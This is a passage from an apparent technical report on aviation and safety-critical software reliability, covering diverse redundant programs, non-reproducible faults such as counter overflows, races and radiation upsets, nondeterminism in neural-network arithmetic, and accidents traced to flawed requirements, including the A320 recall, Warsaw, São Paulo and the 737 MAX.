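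Programs that share a mistake do not always fail on the same tests, so counting shared mistakes is a poor guide to how often programs will fail together. The four programs that compared cosines each failed between 71 and 206 times because of that mistake, but it made more than one of them fail on the same test only eight times. In the straight-line case, one program failed 231 tests and another failed 37, all of them among the 231.

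About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove one-off mistakes more easily than shared misconceptions. They also doubt that developers can rely on chance to make versions different. Hardware engineers look for ways redundant parts could fail together and change the design to avoid them, and Knight and Leveson think software may need something similar. For example, one team might be told to compare angles without using cosines, so that inputs that are hard for one program are easy for another.

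The shared mistakes also weaken a common argument for writing two versions, which is that testers can run them side by side and accept any answer the versions agree on. This saves working out the right answers by hand, but it misses every case in which both versions give the same wrong answer.

### How much voting helps

Knight and Leveson rejected independence, but they did not claim that N-version programming is useless. Their published counts are detailed enough to estimate the benefit, averaged over every possible choice of programs:

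| Arrangement | Failures per million tests if independent | Failures per million tests observed |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 |
| Two programs, both wrong | 0.4 | 13 |
| Three programs, at least two wrong | 1.1 | 37 |

Voting among three programs would therefore cut failures by a factor of about 19, compared with more than 600 if the programs failed independently. Comparing two programs and stopping when they disagree would leave even fewer undetected failures, but the two would disagree about 1,380 times per million tests. Stopping that often is acceptable for a railway signal but not for a flight control system.

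In a 1997 article that Daniels and Tudor quote, Les Hatton used the same experiment to estimate that a three-version system with majority voting is 5 to 9 times better than one version. His factor is smaller partly because he compared the system with a single version "typical of the current state of the art" rather than with the average student program. He concluded that several versions are preferable when failure is costly, since developers could not make "one really good version".

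The estimate depends on one experiment with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, most of them written by students with less than a year's work experience. It also depends on averages, although the programs differed widely. One program produced just over half of all the failures, and eight of the 27 failed less often by themselves than the average group of three did with voting. All 27 had passed their 200 tests, so those tests could not show which programs were more reliable. The worst program failed on about one input in a hundred, so a few thousand tests would almost certainly have exposed it.

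Nobody knows whether a factor of 5 to 9 also holds for much better programs. According to Daniels and Tudor, in a 2000 paper Littlewood and colleagues called Hatton's suggestion "not trustworthy" as a general rule, because the benefit depends on how often versions fail together, which nobody could measure. Daniels and Tudor reply that Hatton never claimed diversity was *always* better value, and they would like to see more studies like his. They also think developers have become better at making a single good version since 1997, partly because computers can now prove much more about a program.

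Testing cannot show that software meets aviation's most demanding reliability targets, whether it consists of one program or two. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at such low failure rates. Even if Hatton's best improvement factor applied, it would only reduce a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour to about 10⁻⁸.

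Supporters of N-version programming criticized the 1986 experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained of inaccurate statements about their work. They wrote that claims of ultra-high reliability for the method were still "unproven hypotheses", and that relying on it where lives are at risk raised ethical questions.

### The dispute over flight controls

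Aviation regulators disagree about whether the same program, developed to Level A, may run in every channel of a flight control system. If that program failed, the pilots could lose all control of the aircraft.

According to Daniels and Tudor, the disagreement goes back to CAST-24, a 2006 position paper from a group of certification authorities' software specialists. CAST-24 discussed relying on development assurance alone for complex functions that are critical throughout a flight, and considered independently written software as one possible safeguard. The paper has since been withdrawn. In 2014, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafted its own position, citing CAST-24, but never formally issued it. The draft describes development assurance as not necessarily sufficient for flight controls and calls for protection against common failures, including those caused by software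 development errors.

EASA staff put the point more strongly at a meeting that Daniels or Tudor attended, saying the agency would not accept development and quality assurance as the only protection against a common failure that causes total loss of flight controls. EASA also stresses that it requires independence but does not insist on dissimilar software, so a manufacturer could presumably offer a simpler backup system of a different design instead.

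Daniels and Tudor object that EASA's position is based on an unissued draft, which relies on a withdrawn paper, and that the three studies by Littlewood and colleagues cited in that paper do not appear to support it. They are right that these studies do not establish any particular gain from diversity. But EASA's claim is mainly about development assurance, and doubts about diversity are not evidence that development assurance is enough. Testing cannot show whether it is enough before an aeroplane enters service, so a second layer of protection is reasonable, even if its benefit is also uncertain.

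A stronger objection is the cost. A second program needs its own team and its own verification, but it gives no protection against a mistake in the requirements if both teams work from the same ones. The manufacturer might do more good by spending the money on checking the requirements or building a simple backup that works on a different principle, like Sizewell B's hard-wired system.

In *Demonstration of Independence and Diversity in the BWRX-300 I&C Architecture* (2025), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the designers of a new reactor to identify common causes of failure that could affect several control systems at once. It also expects them to explain which design features, including which types of diversity, they rely on to prevent such failures.

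The FAA and EASA were still trying to harmonise their positions when Daniels and Tudor wrote in 2022, and they appear not to have published an agreement since. The FAA's single-failure rule can also be read strictly, so a manufacturer that wants to sell an airliner in both the US and Europe has good reason to design for the stricter position.

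## When the same input does not give the same output

Identical channels fail together because they run the same program, which gives the same output for the same input. For the same reason, a tester who recreates the conditions of a failure should see it again. Yet engineers meet many failures they cannot reproduce. When they put the computer on a test bench and feed in the recorded inputs, it works correctly.

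*An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software* (Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi, 2010) sorts faults in the flight software of 18 missions at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, partly by this difference. Testers can easily isolate and remove "Bohrbugs", named after Niels Bohr's orderly model of the atom. "Mandelbugs", named after the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, appear to behave chaotically. The wrong comparison sign in the valve program is a Bohrbug, because every reading of 150 °C triggers it.

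Mandelbugs are harder to find in testing, but Grottke and colleagues point out that engineers may not need to correct them, because trying again after a failure may work. Some Mandelbugs are "aging-related", meaning they cause more trouble the longer a program runs. In a follow-up, *An empirical investigation of fault repairs and mitigations* (2013), Alonso, Grottke and colleagues used the same classes to study what engineers did about such faults.

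Both kinds of fault are human mistakes, and both cause what IEC 61508 classes as systematic failures. The difference between them depends partly on what the engineers know, because a fault that looks chaotic in an anomaly report may become easy to reproduce once somebody finds the missing condition.

### State that builds up

A program that runs for months can accumulate small errors. If it has a memory leak that reserves a kilobyte every minute and never releases it, 512 megabytes of free memory will last about 364 days. Clocks can also drift, because binary numbers cannot represent one tenth of a second exactly. A clock that loses a ten-millionth of a second at every tenth will be 0.36 seconds slow after 100 hours.

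Counters can overflow, as in Daniels and Tudor's example, and one did in a laboratory test of a generator control unit for the Boeing 787. Boeing found that a counter in each unit's software overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, which put the unit into a fail-safe mode. If an airline had powered up the aeroplane's four main units together, they would all have stopped at the same time, and the aeroplane would have lost all its alternating-current power, even in flight. In 2015 the FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off and on again at least every 120 days.

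The figure of 248 days suggests that the counter was a signed 32-bit number that went up a hundred times a second. Such a counter overflows at 2³¹, or 2,147,483,648, which it reaches in 248.6 days.

The four units had the same fault, but they would have failed together only because they had also been running for the same length of time. Starting them on different days would have separated the failures. An engineer looking for common causes of failure in redundant computers therefore needs to check how long each has been running, as well as whether they run the same program.

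Restarting is the usual defence. Hobbs, in *Building Functional Safety into Complex Software Systems, Part II*, calls it "rejuvenation" and says that few flight control systems run for more than 20 hours at a time. Hobbs worked for QNX, which sells operating systems for safety-critical products. A restart clears leaked memory and resets counters, but the fault stays in the program, and safety then depends on maintenance staff keeping to the schedule. Whoever sets the schedule also has to know about the fault. The FAA could set a restart interval of 120 days because Boeing had already found that the limit was 248 days.

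Testers can find such a fault without waiting eight months if they can set the counter themselves. Starting from 2,147,483,000, it would overflow in under seven seconds. They can do this only for counters they know about, so they first have to read the design and list its counters.

### Two tasks and a lost update

Many control programs run several tasks at once, and the processor switches between them or runs them side by side. In an invented example, a plant's computer keeps a count of active alarms. Task A adds one when a vessel gets too hot and task B adds one when a tank runs low. Each task reads the count, adds one to its own copy and writes the result back. The count is 4 when both alarms arrive:

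| Step | Task A | Task B | Stored count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 4 | | 4 |
| 2 | | reads 4 | 4 |
| 3 | | adds one and writes 5 | 5 |
| 4 | adds one and writes 5 | | 5 |

Suppose two tasks, A and B, each add one to a shared count of alarms, which stands at 4. A reads the 4, and B reads it too before A has written its result. Both tasks then write 5, although the count should be 6. If the plant is meant to shut down at six alarms, it keeps running. Each task did what its programmer wrote, and either would have passed any test on its own. With the same alarms, the count would have been correct if A had finished before B began.

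This is a race condition, as were six of the eight issues in Stroud's study of certified modules. If both tasks update the count once a second, at unrelated moments, and each update takes 30 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), the two will overlap about once in 193 days. A week of testing would have a 96% chance of missing the fault, but a company with 500 of these computers would lose two or three updates a day.

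Programmers prevent lost updates with a lock, which makes one task wait until the other has finished. But if task A holds one lock and waits for a second, while task B holds the second and waits for the first, neither will ever continue. Developers of critical systems therefore often avoid sharing data between tasks, or run the tasks in a fixed order.

Testers can also disturb the timing on purpose. Hobbs describes taking up processor time so that other tasks run later than usual, and corrupting data at random to imitate the effect of a race. This makes rare overlaps more common, which helps testers find faults. It cannot show how often those faults would occur in service unless someone works out how much the disturbance raised the rate.

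### Delays on multicore processors

A multicore processor has several processing units, called cores, that run at the same time. The cores usually share a bus, which connects them to main memory, and often some of the cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. A program on one core can push another program's data out of the cache or make that program wait for the bus.

Suppose the valve program has to respond within 5 milliseconds and takes 2 milliseconds when it runs alone. If software for the operators' display, running on a second core, delays 40,000 of the valve program's memory reads by 100 nanoseconds each, that adds 4 milliseconds, and the command to open the valve comes a millisecond late. The command is late because the display software behaved differently, even though the temperature, the valve program and its stored data are the same as before.

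The European guidance, AMC 20-193, appeared in 2022, and the FAA published a matching circular, AC 20-193, in 2024. Under both, applicants have to identify a multicore processor's "interference channels", the routes by which software on one core can affect software on another, and show how they have limited each effect. They also have to check that every program finishes in time when all the software runs together on the final hardware. If they can show that the system keeps programs firmly apart in memory and time, they may verify each program separately.

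The guidance requires an upper limit on running time that the applicant can defend, but not the same time on every run. This is the right target, because a valve that opens after 3 milliseconds on one occasion and 4 on the next is equally safe both times if both are within the limit. Applicants can test only the channels they know about, and it is difficult to find every channel through which one core can delay another. Processor makers design most chips for phones, cars or servers and may not publish every detail of how the cores share resources.

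### Particles that change stored data

High-energy particles from space collide with the atmosphere and produce showers of other particles, a few of which strike electronic circuits in aircraft. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that one such particle can change a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, in memory or in the processor. This is called a single event upset. It does no lasting damage, so the chip works normally in later tests.

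The valve program stores its threshold of 150 as the byte 10010110. If a particle changes the second digit from 0 to 1, the threshold becomes 214. The valve then stays shut at temperatures where the vessel needs water, even though the program's instructions are still correct.

Error-correcting memory repairs many upsets by storing extra digits with each value. According to Daniels, airliners typically use it, but it does not protect data inside the processor. The main defence is redundancy, with a majority vote among three channels. Identical copies of a program could not save Ariane 5, but they work well here because a particle normally strikes only one of them.

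Voting also needs prompt repair. If each of the three channels suffers a harmful upset once in 1,000 hours, together they suffer one about every 333 hours. If the system restores the damaged data within one second, upsets in two channels overlap at a rate of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the damage lasts ten hours, the rate rises to about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

Software can add another layer of protection. Daniels helped to write the program that raises and lowers the landing gear of the Airbus A380. His team kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted, so that each 0 became a 1 and each 1 a 0. For a threshold of 150, stored in eight bits, the copies would be 150, 150 and 105. If one copy changed, the program could restore it from the others. It could also detect a disturbance that set all three to the same number, because the third copy would no longer be the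 inverse of the other two.

A companion document to DO-178C lists many such measures, including repeating calculations and avoiding tests for equality. For example, if a particle changes a count from 50 to 114, a program that counts up and stops only when the count equals 100 will run past its stopping point. Stopping at 100 or more would make it stop early instead, which is often safer.

### The A320 recall

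On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet of altitude, according to the preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

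The suspected component was the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), one of two on each A320 that command the surfaces controlling pitch and roll. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, reports that the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds and "likely" happened during a switchover between ELACs.

On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". According to its notice to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the problem affected only ELAC B hardware running software version L104. Earlier versions on the same hardware were not vulnerable. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aeroplane's structure.

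*Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, puts the recall at around 6,000 aircraft. Airlines had to act before each aircraft's next flight, but could fly it up to three times without passengers to reach a workshop. For many aircraft, this meant loading the previous software version, L103+, for which Airbus allowed three hours' labour.

Two days after the recall, Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, offered two possible explanations for why new software might appear to make an aeroplane more sensitive to radiation. Either the L104 computers had different hardware, or the new version contained an action that depended on a stored condition that a particle could alter. He cited the wording of the European directive, which referred to replacing or modifying the computer, not reinstalling software. Airbus's notice counts against the hardware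 explanation because it let airlines keep the same computer and reload the old program.

Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not check and that lacked protection such as triple copies. He calls this a guess because Airbus has released no further details.

A rough calculation shows how an update could have this effect. If particles flipped one of a million stored digits every 100 hours, and only one of those digits in the old version could move the elevators by itself, a dangerous upset would occur at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. If an update raised the number of such digits to 100, the rate would be 10⁻⁶ per hour with the same hardware and radiation. A fleet of 6,000 aeroplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have about one such event every five and a half years with the old version and 18 a year with the new one.

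In this example, the particle is a random hardware event, and the unprotected data is a design fault. Morgan found this case hard to classify. IEC 61508 has two categories, and an assessor must choose one, but the rate depends on both causes, so changing one changes how much the other matters. Even an accurate reliability table for the chip would not have shown the effect of loading L104.

Radiation's role is less certain than Airbus's announcement suggests. Newser's *Cosmic Ray From Distant Star Suspected in Jet Emergency* reports the view of Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, that solar activity was normal that day and that a cosmic ray from outside the solar system may have been responsible. The preliminary NTSB report mentions neither solar activity nor cosmic rays. It gives only "a concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor, and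 attributes that assessment to Airbus.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, also describes a malfunction only as a possible factor. It keeps the ban on L104 and allows airlines to fit other approved ELACs as well as L103+. When it announced the directive, EASA referred to "a susceptibility introduced by a software update". There is good reason to blame the update, but investigators have not publicly established what triggered the fault on that flight.

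### The Qantas upset

The University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025) describes the JetBlue event as "uncannily similar" to a 2008 accident on a Qantas Airbus A330. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on that accident, *In-flight upset* (2011), is much more detailed than anything yet published on the JetBlue flight.

The A330 had three units that measured its speed, attitude and angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 7 October 2008, during a flight from Singapore to Perth, one unit began to send brief false values, or spikes, while the other two worked normally. The faulty unit probably labelled the value of one measurement as another, for example by sending an altitude marked as an angle.

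The flight control computers had a rule for bad data:

1. If all three angles agreed, the computers used the average of the first two.
2. If either of the first two differed significantly from the others, the computers ignored the new data and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If another spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, the rule could let it through.

On that flight, spikes arrived with this spacing, and the computers commanded the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but the pitch-down threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

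The flight control program was repeatable throughout, but nobody could make the measuring unit repeat its failure. The unit behaved normally after staff turned it off and on, and the investigators never found out what had started the spikes. They considered a software fault, corrupted software, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, and judged each unlikely. They had too little evidence to decide whether a particle strike was the cause.

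Units of this type were known to have produced these spikes only three times in more than 128 million hours. Two of the three cases involved the same unit, in 2006 and 2008. That would have been a remarkable coincidence if every unit had been equally likely to fail, so the ATSB reasonably suspected that a few units had slightly more susceptible hardware.

The weakness in the 1.2-second rule was present on every flight, so the probability of the upset can't be found by multiplying the probabilities of two rare events. Only the spikes were rare. They occurred on three occasions, one of which ended in a pitch-down.

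The airliner's makers had reviewed the design, assessed its safety and tested it by simulation in 1991 and 1992, but none of this work exposed the rule's weakness. They had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit. Afterwards, Airbus redesigned the rule and the unit's maker improved its self-checks. Airbus's redesign removes the fault that turned bad data into a pitch-down, so it works whatever caused the spikes.

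The ATSB classed the upset as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic" and found that one event in over 28 million flight hours was within the acceptable range. The observed rate is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, below the limit of 10⁻⁷, but a single event is weak evidence. Adapting the methods used for failure-free testing to one failure shows only that the rate is below about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ with 95% confidence. Because that bound is above the limit, the design may have met its target, but 28 million hours were too few to show it at that confidence level.

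### Neural network arithmetic

Computer addition can also give different results from the same data, even without an upset or a race. Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Because of this rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the sum.

A common 16-bit format has 11 significant binary digits. Above 2,048, it can hold only even numbers, until the gaps widen further. Adding 2,048, 1 and 1 then gives two answers:

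- (2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048, because 2,049 rounds down to 2,048 each time.
- 2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050.

A neural network, the usual form of learned component, adds up thousands or millions of products to get each output. Graphics processors split these sums among many small units and then combine the partial results. The software may split them differently on another chip, or when it handles more items at once, which changes the order of addition. If a network reports a runway whenever its score is above 2,048, one order may give a score above that threshold while another does not, so the network reports a runway in only one case. Only scores very close to the threshold can cross it this way, so most images would get the same answer either way.

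In generative models, which produce text or images, a small difference can grow. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice affects all later ones. When two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the text may then differ between runs.

In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, asked a language model 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. It used the same prompt each time, with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

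The researchers traced the variation to batching. A service that runs a language model handles requests from several users together, and the number of requests in each batch affected how the software split its sums. One user's answer therefore depended on how busy the service was. When the researchers rewrote the routines to add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. This is evidence that engineers can remove the variation, at least for one model on fixed hardware, but not that the answer is correct.

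Most services also vary their outputs on purpose. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. If the software starts its random number generator from the same number, or seed, and the arithmetic is repeatable, the choices repeat. With a new seed each time, a single test of a request shows only one of many possible answers. If 1% of the answers are dangerous, a tester who repeats the request 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing none of them.

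A failure region is therefore harder to define for a sampled model, because each request has its own probability of failure, whereas each reading given to the valve program either causes a failure or does not. The model's pfd is the average of those probabilities over the operational profile. The formula for failure-free testing still applies if the testers draw both requests and seeds as they would occur in use.

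A component that recognises runways does not need sampling, and its developers can fix the hardware, the batch size and the order of addition. They can also use integer arithmetic, in which the order does not matter as long as nothing overflows. Developers can therefore largely choose whether a frozen model on board an aeroplane gives repeatable output. Repeatability is much harder to obtain from a model that an outside company runs on shared computers and may update.

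### If the full state were known

A defender of the deterministic view can reply that each of these programs is repeatable once its state is completely described. A complete description would include the counter in the 787's control unit, the exact moment at which each task in the alarm program runs, and everyone else's requests to the language model. It could also include the particle. Hobbs, in *Building Functional Safety into Complex Software Systems, Part I*, agrees that programs with many tasks are deterministic "in theory", but says that in practice they have too many states to count and testers often cannot force the system into the state from which they want to start.

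Lee's point that determinism belongs to models applies here, but each item that an engineer adds to the list of inputs makes the model harder to use. What an assessor needs to know is whether testers can see the added items and set them:

| What differs between two runs | Can testers see it? | Can testers set it? |
|---|---|---|
| Counter value or time since restart | Yes, if they know it exists | Yes |
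| Relative timing of two tasks | Partly, though recording it can change it | Roughly |
| Contents of a shared cache | Seldom in full | Partly, by clearing it |
| Digit that a particle flips | Only if a check detects the change | In a test, by changing it deliberately |
| Other requests in a batch | The service's operator can | The service's operator can |

The reply helps if testers can do both. They can restart the system before each demand, as Ladkin's reactor device does, or load the counter with a value just below its limit. Developers can also choose designs with less hidden state, such as a single task that runs to completion before anything else begins. Hobbs quotes British railway industry advice that a device may be better treated as hardware if it has few enough stored states to test them all. An air traffic system has too many states to qualify, but the valve program would qualify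 if it kept no memory of earlier readings.

If the computer recorded its inputs, its clock and the order in which tasks ran, engineers can replay a failure and look for the fault. The A330's flight recorder let investigators connect the spikes to the pitch-down, even though nobody could reproduce the spikes. Recording more of a system's state turns more Mandelbugs into Bohrbugs, but it slows the system somewhat and uses more storage.

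Knowing that hidden state determines the output is of little use to an assessor if nobody can see or set that state. The practical course is to treat the state as random, limit its effects with voting or checks, and estimate how often it causes problems. The tests used for that estimate have to let the state vary as it does in service. For example, tests that restart the computer before every demand would reveal very little about how a 787 generator control unit behaves in its eighth month of continuous power.

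## Software that meets unsafe requirements

A program that is repeatable, runs on healthy hardware and matches its requirements exactly can still cause an accident if those requirements specify the wrong behavior. Suppose a chemist discovers that the reaction in the valve program's vessel can run out of control at 145 °C. The specification requires the valve to open at 150 °C, so even a program with the right comparison sign opens it five degrees too late. That program would still pass every test written from the specification.

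Developers mostly check each stage of their work against the stage before, from the system requirements down to the code. The system requirements have no earlier document to be checked against, so somebody has to compare them with the real world, including how aeroplanes land, how sensors fail and what pilots do in a hurry. The FAA expects applicants to look for errors in requirements, but finding them depends on people imagining the right conditions.

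Daniels and Tudor, who defend the DO-178C process, call requirements engineering the "weak link" in aircraft software. They cite the runway accidents at Warsaw and São Paulo and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The service record they claim for DO-178B and DO-178C excludes accidents like these, in which the software met unsafe requirements.

### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died, a pilot and a passenger. The official findings are in *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994).

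The aeroplane's ground spoilers are wing panels that rise after landing to reduce lift and put weight on the wheels. The requirements allowed them to extend only if both main landing-gear legs were compressed, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers could operate only if both legs were compressed. A leg counted as compressed when it carried at least 6,300 kg. These conditions guard against spoilers or reversers operating in flight, which can cause a crash.

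Other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots approached about 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed if the runway was long enough. They also banked to the right to counter a crosswind. But by then a weather front was passing and the wind was largely behind them. The landing went as follows:

1. The right leg touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots.
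2. About four seconds later, the pilots selected full reverse thrust. The reversers stayed shut because the left leg was not yet compressed.
3. The left leg compressed nine seconds after the right one, 1,525 m along the runway, and the spoilers and reversers began to work.
4. The wheel brakes, which depended on the wheels spinning fast enough, took effect about four seconds after that.
5. The aeroplane left the runway at 72 knots.

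The aeroplane slowed by an average of about 2.1 metres per second every second. At that rate, it would have needed about 1,830 m to stop from its speed at first touchdown, and it had 2,030 m. Without the nine-second delay, it would therefore probably have stopped in the available distance, though the margin is small and the brakes might have gripped less well at the higher speed.

The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause. The tailwind was 18 knots at touchdown, above the limit of 10, and the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. Water on the runway and worn tyres made braking harder. The commission also said that the aeroplane's design had limited the crew's use of the brakes, and it asked Airbus to consider an emergency override. According to The Independent, Airbus had denied before the final report that a design fault caused the crash.

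The engineers had used weight on both legs as a sign that the aeroplane had landed. Both legs usually bear weight within moments of touchdown, but this took nine seconds because the aeroplane was fast and banked, and its wings were still carrying most of its weight. The pilots had added speed and banked for good reasons, but both actions delayed the signal that the computers needed.

### São Paulo, 2007

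On 17 July 2007, another A320 failed to slow down after landing at Congonhas airport in São Paulo. It veered off the runway, crossed an avenue and hit a building and a fuel station. The crash killed all 187 people on board and 12 on the ground. *Accident Investigation* (de Camargo, 2012) describes the inquiry by Brazil's accident investigation centre, where de Camargo works.

Mechanics had deactivated the right engine's thrust reverser, which the rules allowed. The flight recorder showed that the left thrust lever went to idle and then to reverse, as it should have, while the right one stayed in the "climb" position. With a lever at climb, the software would not extend the spoilers or start the automatic brakes. De Camargo writes that the spoiler system "worked as expected".

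The right engine also kept producing forward thrust. According to a notice to operators quoted by FlightGlobal, in three A320 accidents with this lever setting, the automatic throttle raised the thrust of the engine whose lever was left at climb, and the thrust stayed at that level after the automatic throttle disconnected. Sieker (2007), in *Runway Overrun at Sao Paulo-Congonhas, 2007-07-17*, put the deceleration at 1.26 metres per second squared instead of the planned 3.0, and the speed at the edge of the runway at about 100 knots.

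Daniels and Tudor describe the requirement as a condition on the reversers, but according to de Camargo it kept the spoilers and automatic brakes from activating. The requirement presumably exists for pilots who push the levers forward to abandon a landing, when raised spoilers would be dangerous. At São Paulo the inputs contradicted each other. The wheels were on the ground, one lever was in reverse and the pilot was fully pressing the brake pedals, but the one lever at climb overrode these inputs.

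The investigators considered two explanations for the lever reading. The one they thought more likely was that the captain had tried an older procedure, which needed up to 55 m less runway, and had left one lever behind by mistake. The other was a mechanical failure, but the manufacturer put the chance of one happening just at landing below 4 × 10⁻¹¹ per flight hour.

Pilots had made this mistake before, in accidents at Bacolod in the Philippines and at Taipei, so the dangerous condition was known by 2007. Airbus had changed the procedure and offered airlines a warning for a misplaced lever, but the requirement had stayed the same and this aeroplane did not have the warning. In simulator tests, the investigators found that the warning would have let the crew correct the problem in time. De Camargo argues that without it the A320 broke the certification rule on alerting crews to unsafe conditions,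 and that regulators should have made it compulsory.

The design is one of many contributing factors in the official report's list, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces. Others include the pilots' training, the airline's pairing of two captains, and slow regulation. By April 2006, the Brazilian authority was considering a rule that all reversers must work for wet landings at Congonhas, but it didn't adopt the rule until May 2008. The report lists the captain's supposed mistake with the lever as "undetermined".

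### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. To counter this, it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original design. MCAS acted when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the reading from either of two angle-of-attack sensors passed a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

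On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, and the pilots did not fully counter the last few commands. All 189 people on board died. A different crew had met the same fault on the aeroplane's previous flight and completed that flight safely by switching off the stabiliser's electric motor and trimming by hand.

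The FAA then ordered a fuller procedure that required pilots to cut off the motor and leave it off. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right. The crew appear to have cut off the motor, but the stabiliser was already pushing the nose down and they had to keep pulling on the control column. The recorded data suggest that they switched the motor back on about half a minute before the crash. MCAS activated once more, and all 157 people on board died.

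In its functional hazard assessment, Boeing considered the possibility that MCAS would, without cause, move the stabiliser as far as the system could, and rated this hazard "major". Boeing chose this rating because it assumed that pilots would quickly notice the movement, counter it without exceptional skill and follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight. Pilots assessed the hazard again in a simulator, but the rating did not change.

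To test the hazard, Boeing moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would have done, but it did not simulate a failed sensor. On the three flights where a sensor failed, the false reading also triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The three crews reacted differently from each other and from what Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect a crew. Its conclusion drew on preliminary accident reports, and it recognised that training and experience also affect how pilots respond. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* also examined the regulator and includes a section headed "Fragmented Oversight of MCAS".

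The rating mattered because it sets both the allowed probability and the rigour of development. A major condition is allowed to be ten thousand times more probable than a catastrophic one and requires only Level C software. But developing MCAS to Level A would not by itself have helped, because the extra objectives would have given more confidence that the software met its requirements, which were to act on one sensor's reading and repeat its command. A catastrophic rating would have helped because Boeing would have had to show that no single failure could cause the condition, and one false sensor reading could cause it.

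The hazard assessment is therefore a weak point in the scheme. A mistaken belief about pilots lowered the hazard rating, so the design did not have to meet stricter requirements that might have exposed the mistake.

### Leveson's argument

Nancy Leveson, who ran with Knight the 1986 experiment on separately written programs, argues that software-related accidents "are usually caused by flawed requirements", as Daniels and Tudor quote her. In her view, accidents in complex systems often come from unsafe interactions between parts that all work as designed. The Warsaw accident fits this view well because no component had broken when the spoilers stayed down. The 737 MAX accidents fit it less well because each began with a false sensor reading, though MCAS and the alerts then responded to it as designed.

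It is harder to show that flawed requirements, rather than coding mistakes, are usually the cause. Daniels and Tudor say that past aircraft accidents support this, but they list three cases and give no count. Aviation also puts unusual effort into finding coding mistakes, so flawed requirements would make up a larger share of the errors that remain. The proportions may differ in an industry that tests less.

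Leveson's hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then diagram who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back. They ask four questions about every command to identify when it would be unsafe. Finally, they look for ways each unsafe case could arise, including when no part is broken.

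For the command "extend the ground spoilers", the four questions might produce these cases:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It does not come when needed | The aeroplane has landed, but one thrust lever is at climb |
| It comes when it is dangerous | The aeroplane is still flying, or the crew is abandoning the landing |
| It comes too early or too late | The spoilers extend nine seconds after the first wheel touches |
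| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The spoilers stay up after the crew has decided to take off again |

The analysts turn each case into a constraint, such as a maximum delay between touchdown and spoilers, and then ask why the computer might violate it. The computer cannot detect a landing directly and has to infer it from the legs and wheels, so the analysts look for landings in which that inference could be wrong, such as one where a leg carries little weight. A fault tree can include this case too, but engineers who start from component failures may never reach it, because no component has failed.

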